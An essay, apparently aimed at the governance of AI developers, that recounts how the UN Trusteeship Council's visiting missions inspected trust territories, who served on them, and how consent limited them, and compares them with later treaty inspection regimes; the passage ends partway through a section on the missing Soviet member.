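# The UN Trusteeship Council's Visiting Missions as On-Site Inspection, and Their Lessons for Inspecting AI Developers

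## The UN trusteeship system and its visiting missions

A visiting mission was a small team, usually of four people, that the UN Trusteeship Council sent to a territory to see how another state was governing it. The Council sent the first team to Western Samoa in 1947 and was still sending teams in 1973. The members questioned officials, met chiefs and missionaries, took complaints from inhabitants and wrote a report with recommendations, but they could not give orders. Inspectors of companies that train advanced AI models could be similarly limited to advice, and governments and the companies are still working out who should inspect them and on what terms. The missions are a useful precedent partly because the UN printed the inspectors' findings together with the replies of the governments they had inspected.

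### The eleven territories

A trust territory was a dependent territory that one state, the administering authority, governed under a written agreement with the UN. The United Nations (1953) conceded in a booklet for general readers that life there could look much like life in a neighboring colony. The difference was legal. Like a colonial power, an administering authority had full powers of legislation, administration and jurisdiction, but it held them under an agreement that included UN supervision, rather than by right of possession or protection.

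Ten of the eleven territories had been mandates, former German or Ottoman possessions that the League of Nations entrusted to the victors of the First World War. The eleventh, Somaliland, was a former Italian colony. States could also voluntarily place their own colonies under the system, but none did. South Africa refused to bring in its mandate, South-West Africa, despite the objections of most of the General Assembly.

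| Region | Trust territory | Administering authority | Population, early 1950s |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Africa | Tanganyika | United Kingdom | 7,946,000 |
| East Africa | Ruanda-Urundi | Belgium | 4,109,000 |
| East Africa | Somaliland | Italy | 1,242,000 |
| West Africa | Cameroons (French) | France | 3,077,000 |
| West Africa | Cameroons (British) | United Kingdom | 1,400,000 |
| West Africa | Togoland (French) | France | 1,030,000 |
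| West Africa | Togoland (British) | United Kingdom | 410,000 |
| Pacific | New Guinea | Australia | 1,100,000 |
| Pacific | Western Samoa | New Zealand | 85,000 |
| Pacific | Pacific Islands | United States | 57,000 |
| Pacific | Nauru | Australia | 3,200 |

Article 76 of the UN Charter set the aims of the trusteeship system. Paragraph b, which mattered most for the missions, required the administering authority to promote the inhabitants' political, economic, social and educational advancement and their "progressive development towards self-government or independence". The pace, and the choice between self-government and independence, depended on each territory's circumstances and the freely expressed wishes of its people. Of the eleven trust territories, only Somaliland had a date for independence, 1960. The Charter left the timing open for the other ten, and in 1954 a mission to Tanganyika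 started a serious quarrel by proposing a timetable.

The Trusteeship Council supervised the trust territories in detail, under the authority of the General Assembly. The Pacific Islands, as a "strategic" area, came under the Security Council instead. By design, half of the Trusteeship Council's members administered trust territories and half did not. In January 1954 the administering members were Australia, Belgium, France, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the others were China, El Salvador, Haiti, India, Syria and the Soviet Union. If the two halves disagreed on something important, they had to compromise or decide nothing.

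### Reports, petitions and visits

Article 87 of the Charter allowed the Council to learn about conditions in a territory by considering reports from the administering authority, accepting petitions, and arranging periodic visits at times agreed with that authority. A fourth clause allowed "other actions" in line with the trusteeship agreements, but it went unused.

The Council supervised trust territories mainly through annual reports. Each administering authority answered a long questionnaire from the Council, on subjects from political parties to the mileage of piped water, and then sent an official, the special representative, to take questions in New York. The report was the government's account of its own conduct, and it was old by the time the Council considered it. The Council took up most African reports a little more than a year after the end of the year they covered, according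 to the United Nations' *Article 87*, the 1955 and 1956 instalment of the Secretariat's running study of how the organisation applied each article of the Charter.

Petitions were meant to give the Council the inhabitants' side. Any inhabitant could write to the UN directly. One man in the Cameroons asked for a wooden leg, and the leaders of Western Samoa asked for self-government. The volume of petitions became a problem. The Council had dealt with 1,668 under its full procedure by July 1954 and 2,624 by August 1956, when it was also sorting through more than 33,000 communications from the French Cameroons. In-person hearings were harder to get than the UN's publicity suggested. In 1955 and 1956 the Council turned down eight of fourteen requests, three of them because France had dissolved the organisations that made them. It advised three other petitioners to take their grievances to the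 next visiting mission.

By 1961 the Soviet representative was arguing that the Council's handling of petitions had become a formality, since the Council often only referred the petitioner to the administering authority's own comments. He had political reasons to say so, but the weakness was real, because a committee in New York had little means of telling whether the complaint or the denial was true.

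### What the League of Nations lacked

The League of Nations' Permanent Mandates Commission supervised the mandated territories from Geneva and made no inspections. It read annual reports, laws and press cuttings, and questioned officials the governing powers sent. Inhabitants could petition it only through the government they were complaining about, and it did not formally hear petitioners.

In 1925 the League of Nations' Permanent Mandates Commission considered visiting Palestine. Its Spanish member proposed the visit because he was dissatisfied with the official answers to a petition from the Palestine Arab Congress. The Swiss member had been there privately and said that the trip had entirely changed his mind about the country. The Dutch member saw the appeal in theory but doubted that any government would submit to an inquiry that was bound to spread to all of its policy. The British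 member called the idea impracticable because it would turn the Commission into a court with the governing power as defendant. The Commission put off a decision and told the League's Council that it doubted whether it could judge so complex a matter from documents, but the Council asked it to do its best with them.

The League supervised mandated territories largely through documents, though the Commission could also cross-examine officials, sometimes including a territory's own governor. The League's Council also sent special commissions to mandated territories on several occasions between 1924 and 1937, mostly to settle disputes such as the one over the frontier between Iraq and Turkey. The Charter added routine visits, which did not need a crisis to justify them.

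The Trusteeship Council, unlike the Mandates Commission, could visit the territories it supervised, but it was less detached. The Commission's members served as individuals, could not hold posts that made them directly dependent on their governments, and came mostly from states without mandates. The Council's members were governments, and half of them had to defend their own administration of territories.

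### Why every third year

Neither the Charter nor the Council's rules fixed how often a "periodic" visit should happen. The United Nations' *Article 87* for the years up to 1954 describes the debate. In 1945, during the drafting of the rules, one delegate proposed visiting every territory every year, without success. In 1947 the Council considered a draft that called for visits every two years. Other members pointed out that the territories lay in three clusters, in East Africa, West Africa and the Pacific, and that it would be cheaper and simpler for one mission to cover a whole cluster. Visiting one cluster a year would take three years, which was also the term of the Council's elected members. Some delegates preferred not to fix an interval, and the Council eventually asked the General Assembly only to budget for one mission a year.

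The Trusteeship Council sent one regular mission a year, rotating among three regions. Missions went to East Africa in 1948, 1951 and 1954, to West Africa in 1949, 1952 and 1955, and to the Pacific in 1950, 1953 and 1956. If a mission found a problem, the next mission to that region would normally come three years later.

The Council sometimes departed from this pattern for political reasons. In 1955 it sent two missions to West Africa because the General Assembly wanted a special study of Togoland's future. In 1959 it sent two to the Pacific, one of them to Western Samoa alone at New Zealand's request, according to a later United Nations instalment. Independence then removed most of the territories the missions visited. French Cameroons, French Togoland and Somaliland left the system in the first seven months of 1960, followed by Tanganyika in December 1961 and Ruanda-Urundi in July 1962.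 Only Nauru, New Guinea and the Pacific Islands remained.

In 1960 the Council decided to give the Pacific Islands a separate mission so that inspectors could spend longer among the scattered atolls. The United Nations' *Article 87* for the 1960s lists missions to the Pacific Islands in 1961, 1964 and 1967, missions to Nauru and New Guinea in 1962 and 1965, and none in 1963 or 1966. The 1961 mission spent 31 days in the Pacific Islands, only three more than the 1956 mission, which also had three other territories to visit. A team that included Australian, French and Soviet members returned in 1973, according to the title and summary of its report (United Nations, 1973). Palau, the last trust territory, became independent in 1994, and the Council suspended its operations a month later, on 1 November, according to UNCW's *Trusteeship Council*, a university library guide.

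### An ordinary mission, from resolution to resolution

The 1953 Pacific mission is a typical example. A committee of the Council had recommended sending two separate teams because of the distances. Most members preferred one team because it would cost less and could compare all four territories after seeing them. Someone then suggested that the team could split up along the way. Others objected that all four members of the mission had to sign the report and should therefore see everything. The Council resolved to send a single mission and let its members decide whether to split up within a territory.

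The Council also adopted terms of reference for each mission, which barely changed from one to the next. A mission had to investigate the steps taken towards the aims of Article 76 b, follow up issues from annual reports, petitions and earlier missions, and receive new petitions, investigating the serious ones on the spot in consultation with the local administration. From 1951 missions also checked what the inhabitants were learning about the UN. Members who wanted more specific instructions usually lost. In 1952, for instance, the Council rejected an amendment that would have told the West Africa mission to find out whether spending on education and health was rising. Its sponsor thought that vague terms left the mission's powers uncertain. The majority replied that listing three or four topics would draw attention away from the others. Both arguments had merit, but the general wording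 left much to the judgement of each mission's members.

The members of the 1953 mission to the Pacific were Enrique de Marchena of the Dominican Republic, who chaired it, Léon Pignon of France, W. A. C. Mathieson of the United Kingdom and Najmuddine Rifai of Syria. Their governments nominated them, the Council approved them, and Secretariat staff accompanied them. An official in one United Nations meeting record puts the minimum staff for a four-member team at six, including a finance officer.

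They flew west from New York across the United States and the Pacific. They landed at atolls by flying boat to look at schools and hospitals, and drove a jeep down a rough road in New Guinea to meet administrators, missionaries and doctors. They also attended a ceremonial welcome from Samoan chiefs and saw the coral pinnacles that phosphate mining had left on Nauru. Between stops they discussed their draft reports with the staff.

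A mission wrote one report for each territory. The Secretary-General sent it to the administering authority and, usually at the same time, to every other member of the Council. The original rule left publication to the Council, so the public might not have seen the report until after the debate. At its second session the Council changed the rule to let the mission authorise release to the press. By the mid-1950s missions were choosing to delay release by two to four weeks.

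The administering authority then wrote its observations, explaining what it had done about the recommendations or why it would not act on them. At the next session that dealt with the territory, the Council considered the mission's report, the observations and the annual report together. The special representative made a statement and answered questions, members gave their views, and a small committee drafted conclusions for the General Assembly. Finally the Council, by resolution, took note of the mission's report, invited the administering authority to consider the mission's conclusions carefully, and ordered the report printed with the observations.

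This procedure took a little while to settle. The Council began debating the report of the 1948 East Africa mission early in 1949, before the governments had replied, and had to finish at its summer session. Considering later reports as part of the annual review was tidier, but it made a mission's influence harder to trace, because the Council's conclusions could include its findings without attributing them to the mission. The Council partly offset this after a General Assembly request in 1950, when its reports began to set out earlier recommendations by topic, with what the administering authority said it had done about each.

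### The visits as on-site inspection

On-site inspection means that outsiders go to the place where an activity happens, examine it and question the people involved, and report to a supervising body that would otherwise depend on the inspected party's own account. The missions fit that description. How much such a visit can achieve depends on five features:

- **Consent:** whether the inspected party can refuse, postpone or narrow the visit.
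- **Independence:** who picks the inspectors, and whom they answer to.
- **Access:** which places, documents and people they can reach, and for how long.
- **Publication:** who decides whether the public may read the findings, and when.
- **Follow-up:** whether the inspectors may recommend changes, and what happens if the inspected party ignores them.

The inspected government could respond to a mission's report but could not block its publication. The missions had much less power over follow-up. The United Nations wrote in its own booklet that its power in the territories was no greater than that of public opinion. Independence and access varied from mission to mission, and neither mattered until the host government had agreed to a date for the visit.

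## Visits by consent and inspections as of right

Under Article 87 c of the UN Charter, the Trusteeship Council's visits had to be "periodic" and take place "at times agreed upon" with the administering authority. A visit by consent is an inspection whose timing or scope needs the inspected party's agreement. An inspection as of right is one that the party has a legal duty to admit, whether or not it agrees at the time. The visiting missions combined the two, because the Charter required the administering authority's fresh consent to the date of a visit but not to the principle of visits, the subject of the inquiry or the places inspectors saw.

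### What the administering authority had to agree to

An administering authority accepted the principle of visits once, in its trusteeship agreement. In Article 3 of the agreement for Tanganyika, Britain undertook to facilitate periodic visits. The General Assembly and the Council decided whether a visit was necessary, and its dates were settled with Britain. Every trusteeship agreement contained some form of this duty, according to the United Nations study of Article 87 for the years up to 1954. A state that signed no agreement had no such duty. South Africa signed none for South-West Africa, and no visiting mission ever went there.

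Members argued more about the date of visits. The commission that prepared the UN's first meetings had drafted a rule with a set procedure, and the UN Secretariat kept it in the draft it gave the Council at its first session in 1947. The Council would give at least a month's notice of a visit. The administering authority could ask for another date, and the Council's President would then agree one with it. During the debate, one member proposed doubling the notice to two months and letting the authority consider whether the visit was opportune. That would have required the authority's agreement to the visit itself as well as to its date. The Council rejected the proposal, but it also dropped the detailed procedure and kept only a general rule that visits should follow the Charter and the trusteeship agreements.

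A government that turned down every date would have broken its promise to facilitate visits, but the Council had no procedure for ending the deadlock. Even so, the UN's study found no difficulty over dates up to 1954. The President would ask the government's representative which time of year suited it best, and they would agree on a date.

The administering authority had no separate veto over what a mission examined. Under rule 95 of the United Nations rules of procedure, the Council defined each mission's terms of reference and could add special instructions, as long as it kept within the trusteeship agreement. The authority could argue and vote against an instruction in the Council like any other member.

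The Charter was less specific about which places inspectors could enter. Article 87(c) covered whole territories, with no exception for particular districts, but gave inspectors no express right to enter a given prison or read a given file. What they saw depended on their arrangements with the local administration.

The word "periodic" did not set a fixed interval. The Council followed a three-year cycle only by habit, and departed from it when it sent missions to the Pacific Islands in 1959 and again in 1961. In principle it could have sent a mission to any territory a year after the last one, but a government that disliked the idea could refuse to agree to the date and argue that an extra visit was not periodic.

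### The rule on special investigations

Regular visits are poorly suited to emergencies, such as riots that break out a month after a mission has left. Rule 97, which was meant for such cases, let the Council conduct special investigations "in agreement with the Administering Authority" when it thought conditions in a territory made them desirable.

The Secretariat's draft would have let the Council investigate "to the extent provided in any trusteeship agreement" when conditions required it. A government would have consented in advance, by treaty, and could not have refused an investigation that the treaty covered. The final rule instead required consent at the time of the crisis, when a government has most reason to withhold it. But it also let the Council act on a lower threshold and investigate in territories whose agreements made no provision for investigations, if the government agreed.

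Council members revealed their views on consent on 18 April 1947, when they debated a neighbouring draft rule that would have let the General Assembly assign the Council further functions. According to the UN Trusteeship Council's *Nineteenth Meeting* (1947), the British representative called agreement between the UN and the administering authority the essence of the whole system. Without it, he argued, two-thirds of the Assembly could give the Council almost any task. The American representative, whose country did not yet administer a trust territory, replied that the trusteeship agreements mainly set out the duties of the governing states. He said they did not cover all the Council's functions, and that the Council could take on others by itself or at the Assembly's request.

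Belgium suggested, as a compromise, that the Assembly could assign functions in accordance with the trusteeship agreements. The Chinese representative objected that this added a condition the Charter did not contain. He said the Council needed no mandate from the Assembly to perform a function that an agreement already gave it. He had a point, but the British largely got their way. In the final rules, the Council's other functions came from the trusteeship agreements, and the clause about tasks from the Assembly was removed.

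A draft rule would have provided for periodic surveys of each territory's capacity for self-government. These surveys would have gone well beyond a tour by four visitors, because where a trusteeship agreement allowed it, the Council could have tested local opinion through elections, referendums or direct contact with the people.

The Council approved the rules unanimously in April 1947, according to its *Report to the General Assembly* (1947). However, the Soviet Union was the only one of the Council's ten members that had not taken its seat when the session opened. In a statement among the United Nations papers, the Soviet delegation held that trusteeship agreements should change as the territories moved towards self-government. On that view, a government's original terms of consent need not have limited inspection forever.

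The Council made little use of rule 97, later renumbered 96. The first mission, to Western Samoa in 1947, was a special one, and New Zealand welcomed it. But three successive United Nations studies, covering 1955–56, 1957–59 and 1960–66, found that the Council had appointed no special mission under the rule. Although crises arose in those years, the Council had found that it could assign a special inquiry to a regular mission.

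### The dispute over Togoland in 1955

In late 1954 the General Assembly asked the Council to send a special mission to the neighbouring territories of British and French Togoland. The mission was to study whether the two should unite and what should happen to the British territory. Britain governed that territory together with the neighbouring Gold Coast, which would soon become independent as Ghana. The Assembly wanted the findings in time for its next annual session.

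When the Council took up the request in early 1955, El Salvador, India and Syria proposed one mission with two distinct sets of functions, the special study and the ordinary three-yearly visit. France refused, and its representative argued that Article 87 c allowed the Council to send only periodic missions, which would make a special mission unlawful. But a regular mission was due in French Togoland that year, and France would accept the special study if that mission did it as part of its normal work. The sponsors rewrote their draft to meet the objection, and the Council adopted it by 11 votes to none, with one abstention.

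The French argument was a respectable reading of Article 87 c, which mentions only periodic visits, but a weak account of the Council's powers as a whole. The Council had provided for special investigations in rule 97, with France among the members present when the session opened, and Article 87 d, which had not been used, covered "other actions". Winning this argument would still have done the Council little good, because rule 97 also required France's agreement.

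The compromise was rather thin, since the Council gave the mission its special task first and settled its ordinary duties only at the following session, in the summer. The Council also had to arrange a separate mission for the two Cameroons, which a regular West African mission would normally have covered. Nominees of Australia, India, Syria and the United States then spent 16 days in British Togoland and 19 in French Togoland. They wrote a special report with conclusions about both territories, and the Council examined it in November 1955.

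France had avoided a precedent for inspections on the Assembly's demand, and the Assembly had its study on time. France's consent to the visit had not committed it to the findings, and when the Council discussed the report, France also maintained that it was not an administering authority directly concerned.

The Council was also lucky in its timing. The next regular mission to West Africa after 1955 was not due until 1958. If the Assembly had made its request a year later, the Council would have had to choose, given France's argument, between waiting three years and sending a mission that France would not admit.

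France's conduct soon showed how far the legal objection depended on what France wanted. In January 1957, after an invitation from France, the General Assembly sent a commission to French Togoland, outside the regular cycle, to examine how a new constitutional statute was working. The absence of the word "special" from Article 87 c did not prevent the visit.

### The Ruanda-Urundi investigation of 1960

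The Council used the same method after violence broke out in November 1959 between Hutu and Tutsi in Ruanda, the northern part of Belgian-run Ruanda-Urundi. A regular mission to East Africa was due in 1960. At a short session in January and February of that year, the Council directed it to make a special investigation of the conditions and causes of the disturbances.

A separate investigation under the special rule would have needed Belgium's agreement, but a regular mission needed agreement only on its date, and the Council could set its subject by a majority vote. France had insisted in 1955 that a special study must be part of a regular mission's normal functions. By accepting that formula, the Council gained a way to investigate a particular crisis without needing the government concerned to agree to the subject.

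By 1960 the Council had given other missions extra tasks. It had asked the 1958 mission to the Cameroons how the inhabitants should be consulted about their future, and had given the 1959 mission to Western Samoa a similar task when New Zealand wanted the question examined. Ruanda-Urundi was a harder case because the subject was bloodshed under the administering authority's rule.

The special inquiry took time from the mission's regular work. The 1957 mission spent 22 days in Ruanda-Urundi and 40 in Tanganyika, whereas the 1960 mission spent 30 and 22. Tanganyika was moving quickly towards independence by 1960, so a shorter visit may have been defensible, but the two inquiries still had to share a limited number of weeks. The method also worked only because the violence happened to come shortly before a scheduled visit, and nothing in the arrangement would have brought inspectors to Ruanda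 in a year without one, such as 1958.

### Three later treaties with stronger rights of entry

Later treaties gave inspectors more power. Three useful comparisons are special inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons; challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997; and visits by the European Committee for the Prevention of Torture, a Council of Europe body that inspects places of detention. In all three, a state consents in principle by joining, but the arrangements differ in what the state must agree to afterwards.

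| Inspection | Date | Subject | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting mission | Agreed each time | Set by the Trusteeship Council | The territory, with no express right to enter a particular site |
| IAEA special inspection | After urgent consultation | Nuclear material under safeguards | Extra sites in agreement with the state, backed by a demand from the IAEA's Board |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | At least 12 hours' notice before arrival | Another member's stated concern about a breach | Any site, with limits on what inspectors see inside |
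| Torture committee visit | After notification | Treatment of people in detention | Any place of detention |

The IAEA's inspection power is closer to rule 97 than its reputation suggests. Under the model safeguards agreement of the early 1970s, the Agency may seek a special inspection if it considers a state's information and explanations inadequate. The Agency and the state must consult at once, and the Agency may then obtain access to further locations "in agreement with the State", which is nearly the wording the Trusteeship Council used in 1947.

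The difference lies in what can happen after a refusal. The IAEA's Board of Governors can decide that access is essential and urgent and call on the state to grant it without waiting for arbitration. If the state still refuses, the Board can find it in breach and report it to the UN Security Council. Even then, inspectors cannot force their way in. (Routine inspections of declared nuclear sites are another matter. States admit them regularly, and some come without warning.)

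Two uses of the IAEA's power to conduct special inspections are well documented, and in both, access depended on the government's consent. In 1992 the new government of Romania invited a special inspection, which uncovered a small plutonium experiment from the Ceaușescu years. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for access to two sites at Yongbyon in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April, but the inspectors did not get into the sites.

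On paper, a challenge inspection is much stronger. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request one at any location in another member's territory, and the accused state has no veto. The treaty organisation's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, within 12 hours of receiving the request, if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. The inspected state must provide access within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country. It may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by covering equipment, and it negotiates with the inspectors over how much they see.

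No state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first quarter-century. The likely reasons are political. The requesting state has to formally accuse another state, may have to reveal intelligence, and will look foolish or malicious if the inspectors find nothing. It might also invite a challenge in return. The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations, but there is little evidence either way because the power went unused.

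The torture committee has a strong right of entry and uses it often. Under its 1987 convention, once it has notified a government that it intends to visit, it may go at any time to any place where a public authority is holding people. It can interview detainees in private. A government may object to a particular time or place only in exceptional circumstances and on listed grounds, such as national defence or serious disorder. The two sides must then look for a way to let the committee do its work promptly. The committee began its visits in 1990 and had made more than 500 by the mid-2020s, a large share of them outside its periodic programme.

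A state that joins gives up most of its say over entry but keeps most of its say over publication. The committee's reports are confidential unless the government asks for publication. If a government will not cooperate or improve conditions, the committee can issue a public statement by a two-thirds vote of its members, as it first did over Turkey in 1992. An administering authority, by contrast, had a say over the date of a visiting mission but could not suppress its report.

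### How much consent weakened the visits

Inspections that need the host's consent can still be worthwhile, despite the risk that a government with something to hide will refuse. Visiting missions went out almost every year even though they needed agreement on a date. Challenge inspections need no consent from the accused state, but nobody asked for one in 25 years.

I think whether one state has to accuse another better explains how often inspectors go. Visiting missions came on a regular schedule, so a government could receive one without admitting that anything was wrong. The torture committee sends its own teams, so no government has to denounce another. A challenge inspection begins when one state formally states that it suspects another of cheating. If this is right, the word "periodic" helped the Trusteeship Council even though it also limited it.

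Consenting to a visit can also lead to more international supervision than a government intended. France invited the commission to French Togoland, presumably hoping for approval of its new statute. After the commission reported, the General Assembly elected a commissioner to supervise the territory's April 1958 elections, in which the opposition under Sylvanus Olympio defeated France's allies.

The record of smooth agreement over visits is weaker evidence of governments' willingness than it seems, because the Council may have avoided asking for things it expected a government to refuse. Something like this happened in 1955, when the sponsors of the Togoland mission changed their text before the vote.

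Governments could also sometimes refuse to cooperate without serious consequences. In December 1957 Britain announced that it would no longer comment on recent petitions from members or branches of the Union des Populations du Cameroun, a nationalist party. France, which had dissolved the party in 1955, took a similar position on its petitions. The Charter provided for the Council to examine petitions in consultation with the administering authority, and at its next session the Council left 82 of these petitions unexamined and reported the facts to the General Assembly. Both governments already faced criticism there every year, so the report added little pressure. When North Korea refused to open sites to inspectors in 1993, the matter reached the Security Council, but the sites stayed closed.

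The clearest disadvantage of agreeing a date was that the mission lost the element of surprise. How much that mattered depended on what the inspectors were looking for. A government with two months' warning could repaint a hospital, move a prisoner or warn a critic to stay at home, but it could not build a school system or train a generation of African officials before the mission arrived, and it could hardly hide that it had failed to do so.

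## Who served on the missions and whom they answered to

An inspector is independent to the extent that nobody with a stake in the findings can shape them. That depends on who nominates, pays and instructs the inspector, and on what career the inspector goes back to. Members of a visiting mission formally answered to the Trusteeship Council, but their own governments had nominated them and would usually employ them again when they returned home.

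### Individuals or governments

The commission that prepared the UN's first meetings drafted a looser rule. It would have let the Council send delegates, Secretariat officials or outside experts, chosen for competence and integrity and preferably not nationals of the state that governed the territory. When the Council discussed the draft in 1947, according to the United Nations study of those years, members disagreed about whether to appoint particular people or to choose states and let them pick their own representatives. Some said the Council could not make a government release a particular person. Others replied that a mission represented the Council, so the Council should not leave the choice to governments. Under the final rule, the Council appointed the members, preferably from among its own representatives. It dropped the preference about nationality, which it thought unnecessary and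 likely to offend the administering authorities.

In practice the Council chose four of its member states, two that administered trust territories and two that did not. Each state nominated one person, usually from its own delegation, and the Council confirmed the nominees. Under the rules, the members were then responsible only to the Council.

In July 1948, nine days before the first regular mission was due to leave for East Africa, the Council argued about whether mission members represented their governments. Francis Sayre of the United States, who had led the mission to Western Samoa, said that they served as individuals, according to the UN Trusteeship Council's *Seventeenth Meeting* (1948). Semyon Tsarapkin of the Soviet Union objected that the Council consisted of states and that its missions should too. If the Council chose people for their personal merits, he said, some states might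 never get a turn. He added that states without trust territories might have their own idea of who was competent. Pierre Ryckmans of Belgium pointed out that Count Bernadotte, the UN mediator in Palestine, did not represent Sweden.

Awni Khalidy of Iraq thought it a fallacy that mission members would represent the whole Council, because anyone, however competent, would to some degree represent his government. The New Zealand delegate agreed that nobody could cut himself off from his government completely. He wanted the Council to appoint qualified people who would represent their governments while answering to the Council. This principle is confused, but it is a fair description of what happened.

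The arrangement was confusing. When the Costa Rican delegate, who was only standing in, was asked whether he would serve, he said that a representative of Costa Rica could go but he himself could not. Ryckmans then proposed that the Council simply approve the governments' nominations. Sayre refused, saying that the Council appointed individuals, and Ryckmans withdrew the proposal. The Council appointed the Chinese and Australian nominees by name, and another Costa Rican eventually took the fourth place.

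Sayre won the argument about wording, but governments still chose who served. In July 1949 Sir Alan Burns, the British representative, told the Council that his government had nominated him for the 1950 Pacific mission. The Council approved him at once by 9 votes to 1, with 1 abstention, according to the UN Trusteeship Council's *Verbatim Record of the Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1949). In 1951 Khalidy, who had been sceptical in 1948, suggested choosing the countries first and approving their nominees later, and the Council did so.

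In 1948 some delegates to the General Assembly suggested giving one place on each mission to a UN member from outside the Council. The Council's President replied that the rules already allowed this. In 1952 the Assembly recommended that, if the Council ran short of its own representatives, it should consider asking other UN members to nominate qualified people. A committee of the Council wanted to do this only in exceptional cases and preferred to call on people who had sat on the Council before. It reasoned that sitting representatives knew the Council's interests and methods, and could use what they had seen on a mission when they returned to its debates.

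By the late 1960s the Council no longer always confirmed mission members by name. At a 1967 meeting, which the catalogue entry for the UN Trusteeship Council's *Trusteeship Council, 34th session* (1967) dates to 29 June, the Council had to set up its 1968 mission to New Guinea. The chosen delegations were not ready to nominate anyone, so the draft resolution listed only the countries and left the members' names blank. One delegate recalled that the Council usually approved names. The American representative replied that the Council had left them blank at earlier sessions and that nothing else was practical.

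China's representative objected. According to the United Nations' summary, he argued that members were supposed to serve as individuals responsible only to the Council, so the Council ought to know whom it was approving. He hoped governments would nominate people in good time in future. Nobody pressed the point to a vote. The Council let the four delegations designate the members and let the members elect their own chairman.

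Confirmation had never been a stiff test. The Council had approved Burns within minutes, and it had approved the 1948 team when its departure date was already fixed. But confirmation did give the other members a chance to object to a particular person, and without it the claim that the Council appointed individuals was barely true.

### Instructions, money and staff

The Council had a better claim to control the instructions, because it wrote the terms of reference and no government had the right to add to them. A diplomat serving on a mission could still know what his foreign ministry hoped the report would say.

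The UN budgeted for the missions' travel, and the General Assembly approved the money. Members normally belonged to their countries' delegations, so their governments presumably kept paying their salaries. The administering authority hosting a mission could also contribute. Victor Hoo, the Secretariat's head of trusteeship, said in the UN Trusteeship Council's *Verbatim Record of the Twentieth Meeting* (1949) that a mission could move about more freely if the authority supplied free transport. This would also have saved the UN money, but it would have left the inspectors indebted to the authority they were inspecting.

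Secretariat staff had more influence than their title suggests. Hoo explained that the staff had to include experts on the territories because they wrote the first draft of each report. The mission's members revised and signed the text, but the staff, whom no single government had nominated, decided what the first draft contained.

This worried some delegates. In January 1950 the UN Trusteeship Council spent parts of two meetings debating whether the Secretariat would "assist" a mission or merely "service" it. Khalidy feared that staff told to assist a mission might use that as grounds to act against its wishes. Burns said that when he worked in colonial government, the secretariat had known its place. Hoo answered that staff might have a duty to remind a mission's members of their terms of reference. The Council sensibly decided that the mission would determine which services it needed after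 consulting the Secretary-General, who alone would choose the staff. The same clause provided for help from local officials, whom the local administration would choose.

Missions could also take experts, but seldom did in the early years. The 1947 mission to Western Samoa brought Felix Keesing, an anthropologist from Stanford University, and no other mission up to 1954 had an outside consultant. For the 1967 mission to the Pacific Islands, the Council authorised one expert on agriculture and one on economic development, if the mission wanted them. According to the United Nations, the experts were to have no independent status and to act only as consultants. This kept responsibility with the four members, and it meant that an expert who disagreed with them had no right to record the disagreement in the report.

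### What the rosters show

The Council sent 22 missions between 1947 and 1968. The first had three members and every later one had four, split equally between administering and non-administering states. From 1948 to 1962, a member from an administering state chaired the missions in even years and one from a non-administering state in odd years. Thirteen people served twice, so the missions built up some experience of their own.

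With one technical exception, no mission included a national of the state that ran the territory it was visiting. The Council had thought this rule too offensive to write down. The exception was Nauru, which Australia governed on behalf of Britain, New Zealand and itself. British members inspected the island five times.

The rule did not keep out colonial officials from other countries. At least ten members had been governors or high commissioners, most of them within the previous ten years.

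| Member | Mission | Earlier post |
|---|---|---|
| Francis Sayre (United States) | Western Samoa, 1947, chairman | High commissioner to the Philippines |
| Pierre Ryckmans (Belgium) | Western Samoa, 1947 | Governor-general of the Belgian Congo |
| Sir Alan Burns (United Kingdom) | Pacific, 1950, chairman | Governor of the Gold Coast |
| Léon Pignon (France) | Pacific, 1953 | High commissioner in Indochina |
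| Sir John Macpherson (United Kingdom) | Pacific, 1956, chairman | Governor, later governor-general, of Nigeria |
| Jean Cédile (France) | East Africa, 1957 | Governor of French Togoland |
| Sir Andrew Cohen (United Kingdom) | Western Samoa, 1959 | Governor of Uganda |
| Alfred Claeys Boúúaert (Belgium) | Pacific, 1959 | Governor of Ruanda-Urundi |
| Sir Hugh Foot (United Kingdom) | Nauru and New Guinea, 1962, chairman | Governor of Jamaica, then of Cyprus |
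| Delmas Nucker (United States) | Nauru and New Guinea, 1962 | High commissioner of the Pacific Islands |

Several of these men had administered territories that missions inspected. Macpherson governed Nigeria, including the British Cameroons, which missions inspected in 1949 and 1952. In 1956 he led the mission to the Pacific Islands, then administered by Nucker, and six years later Nucker inspected New Guinea. Claeys Boúúaert inspected West Africa in 1949 and governed Ruanda-Urundi from 1952 to 1955. A mission inspected Ruanda-Urundi during his term, and he later served as an inspector again.

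Administering states also inspected one another's territories. An Australian was on the team that visited British Togoland in 1955, a Briton chaired the mission to Australian-run New Guinea in 1956, and another Australian went to British Tanganyika in 1957. A government whose nominee wrote a harsh report could expect the other government's nominee to inspect its own territory before long. Even without a bargain, this gave both governments a reason to be lenient.

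Members' later careers are harder to judge from a roster. Macpherson became permanent head of the British Colonial Office later in 1956, which put him in charge of the department responsible for Britain's own trust territories. An inspector can hardly be closer to the business he inspects, although this does not prove that he softened anything. Foot resigned from his UN post in October 1962 over British policy in Rhodesia, a few months after his mission had urged Australia to move much faster towards an elected parliament in New Guinea. Mason Sears, the American who broke with his government in 1954 over a date for Tanganyika's independence, chaired the East African mission of 1960, so a government evidently did not always drop a member who defied it.

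Because governments nominated the members, the Council also had little say over gaps in a team. In 1951 the UN's Economic and Social Council called for women on the missions. A Trusteeship Council committee replied that member states would have to propose women and said it hoped they would. The rosters contain no woman before Angie Brooks of Liberia, who served in 1964 and chaired the 1967 mission. In the late 1960s a petitioner in New Guinea asked for a woman member with whom the territory's women leaders could speak freely, apart from the men.

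### The missing Soviet member

No Soviet member served on any of the 22 missions. The first two had none because the Council chose their members while the Soviet Union was not taking part. The Soviet delegation was also absent in January 1950, when the Council was settling the arrangements for that year's Pacific mission.

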